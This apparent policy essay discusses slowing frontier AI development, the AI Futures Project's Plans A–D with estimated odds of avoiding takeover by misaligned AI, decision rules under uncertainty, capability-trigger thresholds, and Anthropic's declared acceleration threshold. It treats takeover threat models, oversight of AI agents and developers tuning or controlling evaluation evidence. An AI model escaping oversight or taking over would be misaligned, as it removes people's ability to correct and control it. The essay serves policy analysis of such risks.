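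They had not agreed on how much AI development should slow. President Trump was also unconvinced. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was a bid for favourable regulation or an election tactic.

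That challenge is hard to meet because rivals could overtake a company that slows down alone, and companies that slow down together may break US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

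Each company can still act independently. The antitrust problem largely disappears if the government sets the limit. Lawmakers could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but companies might use the exemption to keep out newcomers. OpenAI argued in a June policy paper that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI. This principle is reasonable, but it also lets a company keep racing until a law passes. In November, Amodei followed his essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps by Anthropic.

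### Whether the United States can afford pacing

Berkowitz quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. The AI Futures Project thinks the US has more time than its lead of four to eight months suggests, because Chinese companies distil American models and use American discoveries. It thinks a US halt would slow them too, and that they would need about a year to catch up.

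Parrack argues that the more important lead is in compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a comparable Chinese one. Parrack estimates that, if both had equally good AI, the American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could therefore give up a large share of its research compute and still keep pace with the Chinese one.

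Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. Leading companies use about half their compute for AI research, according to estimates that Kokotajlo cited to a Senate subcommittee in September. He suggested cutting this to about 10 per cent. If the American company did so while the Chinese company continued to use half, the American company would have 0.7 times as much research compute as the Chinese one and go about 0.84 times as fast. It would lose about two months of its lead each year, so a six-month lead would last around three years.

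The result is much worse if China pools its compute. Against three equal Chinese companies working as one, the American company would go about half as fast and lose a six-month lead within a year. It could speed up again before then, but only if the government noticed in time. Smuggled chips or a breakthrough in China would also shorten the time before the lead is lost. This simple calculation leaves out any feedback from better AI.

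Pacing may also delay progress less than it seems if it prevents setbacks like OpenAI's, which Parrack says set the company back by weeks to months. But one company's bad year is too little evidence that slower work would prevent enough setbacks to make up for the lost time.

Moderate pacing therefore seems sustainable for a year or so, perhaps longer, if the US protects its models from theft and can see what China is doing. A slowdown of many years would require China to slow down too.

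### Plan A and its rivals

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to such a slowdown. The group calls it "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In 2029, both countries declare their AI chips and admit each other's inspectors. They stop all new training while they fit data centres with devices that can verify the halt, though companies can keep serving customers with existing models. Research resumes in 2030, almost entirely in public, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment before moving towards superintelligence in 2040.

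The alternatives include Plan B, in which the US sabotages Chinese AI to gain time for safety, and Plan C, in which the leading American company spends part of its lead on safety. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the group's comparison. Its takeoff runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that could take over, and the chances of avoiding a takeover are Eli Lifland's estimates:

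| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: US regulation without sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company uses some of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: continued race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

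*More time makes AI much safer.* Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact figures, and they don't depend on time alone. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D but has a 15-point better chance, presumably because the leading company also takes more care. The authors also disagree about Plan C: two of them put the risk of a takeover at about 70 per cent, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20 per cent. Their estimates for Plan A run from 19 to 30 per cent, so if Greenblatt is right about Plan C, Plan A would hardly reduce this risk. The two sets of estimates may rest on different assumptions, however. Someone who shares Greenblatt's optimism would need another reason to prefer Plan A, such as preventing a few people from controlling all the most powerful AI.

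Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that China would agree to the deal. China has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, the post reasons, so an enforced tie would suit it. But the US has to agree as well. In the AI Futures Project's story for Plan C, talks fail because the Americans won't admit Chinese inspectors to their data centres, whereas in Plan A they do admit them. A reader responding to the project's announcement objects that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to strike this deal would probably seize the AI companies first.

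*Inspectors could catch cheating.* Most AI chips come from a few factories and sit in very large data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The figure of a decade depends heavily on algorithmic progress slowing down. With 1.5 per cent of the chips, a project would need algorithms 67 times as efficient to match what all the chips can do today. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, as they have recently, this would take less than four years. Legal projects would have moved further ahead by then, but the secret one could still be dangerous. Plan A includes efforts to slow work on algorithms, but it also calls for publishing most of what researchers discover.

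*The deal would last.* Arms control agreements have a mixed record. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before expiring in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A deal with a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. A collapse could also start a faster race, because both countries would have more chips than before. To prevent this, under Plan A China would build new data centres in Canada and the US would build them in Mongolia, so each would lose those chips if the deal failed. Either government seems unlikely to accept that arrangement.

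Plan B doesn't depend on Chinese cooperation, but it risks war, and the authors worry that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. Plan C requires the least from governments, but a few months may not be enough for small, rushed safety teams, and a company can easily persuade itself that it has done enough. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders an earlier set of plans by how much political will they need, from a ten-year international effort down to a small safety team inside one company. The safest plan in the table is also among the least likely because it needs so much political will.

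Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even Plan A would carry roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Some critics prefer an indefinite halt. The authors are sympathetic, but they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime.

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that regulating American companies first and bringing in China later may be better, which would make C+ a step towards Plan A. American companies would gain some time even if talks with China failed. But a country that has already slowed down has less to offer in exchange for China doing the same.

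## Choosing measures when nobody knows which scenario is coming true

A government that can't afford every safety measure has to choose some before it knows which scenario it is in. It could choose the measure with the best average result, the one it would regret least, one that is good enough in every scenario, or the best one for the scenario where action can achieve most. Each of these rules can lead to a different choice.

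### Four rules and one table

Suppose exactly one of three scenarios will come true: uneven progress (a 60 per cent chance), rapid progress (30 per cent) or a jump (10 per cent). A planner can afford only one measure. The invented payoffs below show how much each measure would improve the outcome compared with doing nothing, minus its cost.

| Measure | Uneven | Rapid | Jump | Expected value | Largest regret |
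|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by domain | 50 | 20 | 10 | 37 | 100 |
| Securing model weights | 30 | 40 | 30 | 33 | 80 |
| Outside access to internal models | 20 | 60 | 40 | 34 | 60 |
| Pacing | −20 | 120 | 20 | 26 | 70 |

To find the measure with the *highest expected value*, the planner multiplies each payoff by the scenario's probability and adds the results. For tests by domain, this gives (0.6 × 50) + (0.3 × 20) + (0.1 × 10) = 37, the highest of the four measures. This rule gives the best average result over many such decisions, but it requires probabilities and gives no special weight to avoiding a disaster.

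Under the rule of *smallest worst-case regret*, a planner chooses the measure whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. Regret is the difference between a measure's payoff and the best payoff available in the same scenario. If progress is rapid, a planner who chose tests gets 20 instead of the 120 that pacing would have brought, a regret of 100. Outside access never has a regret above 60, so the planner chooses it. This rule needs no probabilities, but the result can depend on options that nobody chooses. If pacing became politically impossible, the largest regret would fall to 30 for outside access and 20 for securing weights, so the planner would switch to securing weights.

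The planner can look for measures that are good enough in every scenario by setting a minimum payoff and rejecting any measure that falls below it in any scenario. With a minimum of 25, securing model weights is the only measure that passes. This rule suits the Government Office for Science's scenarios because they come without probabilities. However, the minimum is arbitrary, and changing it changes which measures pass. At 20, outside access also passes, and at 35 nothing does.

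Under the rule of *most effect where action can still change the outcome*, the planner multiplies each scenario's probability by the most that any measure could achieve there. This gives 30 for uneven progress, 36 for rapid progress and 4 for a jump. The planner therefore prepares for rapid progress and chooses pacing, which has the lowest expected value of the four measures because it does harm in the most likely scenario. The rule is a useful shortcut for someone who can't fill in the whole table. A complete table makes it unnecessary, because payoffs measured against doing nothing already include how much action can achieve.

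### How far the probabilities must move

The choice by expected value is sensitive to the probabilities. This table keeps the chance of a jump at 10 per cent and moves the rest between uneven and rapid progress:

| Chance of rapid progress | Tests | Weights | Outside access | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 32 | 30 | 12 |
| 30% | 37 | 33 | 34 | 26 |
| 36% | 35 | 34 | 36 | 34 |
| 40% | 34 | 34 | 38 | 40 |

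Outside access ranks above tests once the chance of rapid progress passes 34 per cent, and pacing ranks above outside access from 38 per cent. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a few points, as the 30-point spread in the November forecasts of AGI shows.

An error close to one of these crossover points loses little expected value, because the best measures there are nearly equal. Larger errors lose much more. If the true chance of rapid progress were 60 per cent, tests would have an expected value of 28, outside access 46 and pacing 68. A planner who doubts the 30 per cent estimate could therefore reasonably choose outside access, which is three points worse than tests if the estimate is right but 18 points better if the true chance is 60 per cent.

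### When a less likely scenario deserves more effort

Suppose slow progress has an 80 per cent chance and rapid progress 20 per cent, but a year of a safety researcher's work achieves six times as much if progress is rapid, perhaps because few people have prepared for it or because slow progress would leave time to solve the problems anyway. The expected value of a year's work is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the slow scenario and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for the rapid one.

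A more dangerous scenario doesn't always deserve more effort. If takeoff were too fast for any preparation to help, extra work on that scenario would achieve nothing. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritize measures they can carry out quickly.

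Critics object that this reasoning lets planners neglect the future they expect. Taken literally, the calculation above does assign every researcher to the rapid scenario, because it assumes that the hundredth researcher on a problem helps as much as the first. If the benefit in each scenario rises with the square root of the effort, the best split is 1.2² to 0.8², or about 69 per cent for the rapid scenario and 31 per cent for the slow one.

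The factor of six is a more serious problem, because it is a guess. If it were below four, the slow scenario would deserve more effort. Anyone who wants to work on an unlikely disaster can use the calculation to justify doing so by assuming a large enough factor. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

The harm from failing to prepare tends to be vivid and easy to blame on someone, while the costs of too much precaution are often overlooked. Regulation written too early may favour large companies over start-ups or hinder defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Planners who favour work on an unlikely scenario because they expect it to achieve more should therefore write down why they expect this, and check how far that advantage could shrink before they would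 choose differently.

### Which policies depend on dates

Planners can avoid some of these guesses by first separating the policies that depend on when advanced AI arrives from those that don't. According to Sarma and colleagues, technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their progress and forums for international coordination are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it comes soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it coming later. Sarma and colleagues ask decision-makers to state such assumptions openly and to plan when to revisit them.

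They also recommend a different signal for action in each area of policy:

| Policy area | When to act | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous ability | Access to models before release |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Steady funding, since stopping and restarting is costly |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Retraining programmes and benefit systems, which take years to build |

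Sarma and colleagues would plan security for the shorter plausible timelines, because setting up an evaluation team too early does far less harm than failing to foresee a dangerous ability. Their advice on research is less convincing, because public support for AI research may itself speed up AI, so it isn't neutral between the scenarios.

### Building a trigger

A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that sets off a prepared action or a review. It lets a planner delay an expensive measure until there is better evidence for it. Suppose the planner in the example starts with tests and watches for a sign that has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if progress will be rapid and 20 per cent otherwise. If the sign appears, the chance of rapid progress rises from 30 to 63 per cent. The expected value of pacing is then about 71, compared with 46 for outside access.

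An indicator should change before the harm occurs, and somebody other than the developer should be able to check it. Sarma and colleagues consider AI speeding up AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They suggest that planners revise any assumption of slow development if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. The division of compute is probably the easiest for outsiders to verify, because they can count chips and inspect records of how the chips are used. But it shows only what a company is trying to do and doesn't measure how well its AI can do it.

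The planner sets a threshold below the level of ability that would be dangerous without new safeguards, to allow for delay.

*Allow for delay.* Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at 100 and doubles every four months, and testing plus the response takes eight months. If the planner waits until the ability reaches 100, it will have reached 400 by the time the response takes effect. Eight months is two doublings, so the threshold must be a quarter of the dangerous level, or 25. The ability then reaches 50 after four months and 100 after eight, just as the safeguards are ready. In general:

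threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Ability doubles every | Delay of 4 months | Delay of 8 months | Delay of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 71% of dangerous level | 50% | 35% |
| 4 months | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 2 months | 25% | 6% | 2% |

The threshold also depends on the time between tests. If the developer tests every six months, a model could pass the threshold the day after a test. This raises the total delay in the example from eight months to 14 and lowers the threshold to 9 per cent. With tests every three months, the threshold would be 15 per cent.

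The change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, illustrates the difficulty. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. That description of the science is fair, but uncertainty about the right size is a reason to choose a larger buffer.

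A very low threshold causes false alarms, because progress may slow after the trigger goes off. Responding faster is a better solution where possible. In the example, cutting the delay from eight months to four raises the threshold from 25 to 50.

Somebody needs the authority, money and instructions to act as soon as the threshold is crossed. Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, and want triggers to prompt a reassessment instead. They point out that policy has not changed dramatically even though AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

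Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company used to have a binary rule that if its AI reached a certain threshold, it would stop training unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. In February 2026, it replaced the rule with more flexible responses, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, so it was never as binding as many people thought.

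Flexibility helps planners avoid a drastic response to a bad measurement, but a review with no deadline can easily become a way to do nothing. Planners could make minor, reversible steps automatic and leave major ones to judgement. For example, crossing a threshold could give outside auditors access within a week and require a decision about pacing within two months.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

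Anthropic's policy contains a trigger for the rapid scenario, and the company says it has now met it. The threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For the second, three things must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
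- AI's automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or chips.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so at the doubled rate it grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

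Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026 and admits that it has been hard to make precise. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI keeps it at its old level. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the revised threshold isn't met. Anthropic excludes such cases because the overall pace might stay constant, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

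On 6 November, a day after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the acceleration supports her reading. But the threshold requires doubling the *fastest* earlier rate, and METR's comparison period included some fairly slow progress, so on a strict reading, roughly doubling that period's average rate might not be enough.

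Anthropic reached a similar conclusion four days later, but on a different basis. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its sale of shares:

| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
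| 10 November | It has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

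Counting expected acceleration is sensible because benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them. It serves the same purpose as the safety margin in the delay calculation. But it makes the decision depend on forecasts, and Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to slow down. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, systematically assess its models' alignment, and publish reports for external review. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't.

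Anthropic would delay development in two cases. In the first, it has a *highly capable* model (one that crosses this threshold) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. The first case seems unlikely, since OpenAI's best model nearly ties with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's capability index.

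In the 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It updated its policy page on 2 December, but the latest version of the policy there was still the one from July. Anthropic had prepared a list of measures, so the trigger was more than a warning. But a trigger works best if the company decides what meeting the threshold implies before that happens.

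### How triggers fail

A jump can carry AI past the threshold and the dangerous level at once. Suppose the threshold is 25, the dangerous level is 100, and the last model tested scored 20. If the next model scores eight times higher, at 160, the eight months of preparation begin too late. Allowing for a seven-month jump, the size of Claude Mythos Preview's, would mean widening the margin from eight months to 15 and lowering the threshold to about 7.

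Planners can instead tie some triggers to events that come before a jump. For instance, they could require extra tests and safeguards before any training run much larger than the last. This trigger would miss a jump that came from a new algorithm. Protections that take a long time to build and are useful in every scenario, such as security for model weights, shouldn't wait for a trigger.

Saturation, when leading models score so close together that a test can hardly be used to distinguish them, is a slower problem. Sarma and colleagues recount that on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023. Many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. A trigger that depended on a large rise in that score could now never go off, however capable AI became. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant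 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A planner can decide in advance to treat a saturated test as a crossed threshold until someone builds a harder test. Anthropic made a related change in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive argument that its models were far enough from each threshold. A test that every model passes can't support that argument. The drawback is that the company itself judges whether the argument is good enough.

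A developer that controls the evidence can prevent a trigger from going off, or make it impossible for others to tell whether it should have. Sarma and colleagues describe how the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the model it released. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed to it were not told this.

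Anthropic sets its own threshold, holds most of the data and decides what to publish. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, the report did not consider that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's November assessment. Five days after that assessment, the company based its decision about the threshold on the same kind of evidence. Anthropic did declare the threshold met despite controlling the evidence, but it did so in a document for investors, where omitting a known risk can bring legal penalties.

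Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the share of the company's research led by AI. This would help outsiders check whether a trigger threshold had been crossed, provided the evaluators could announce it without the company's permission.
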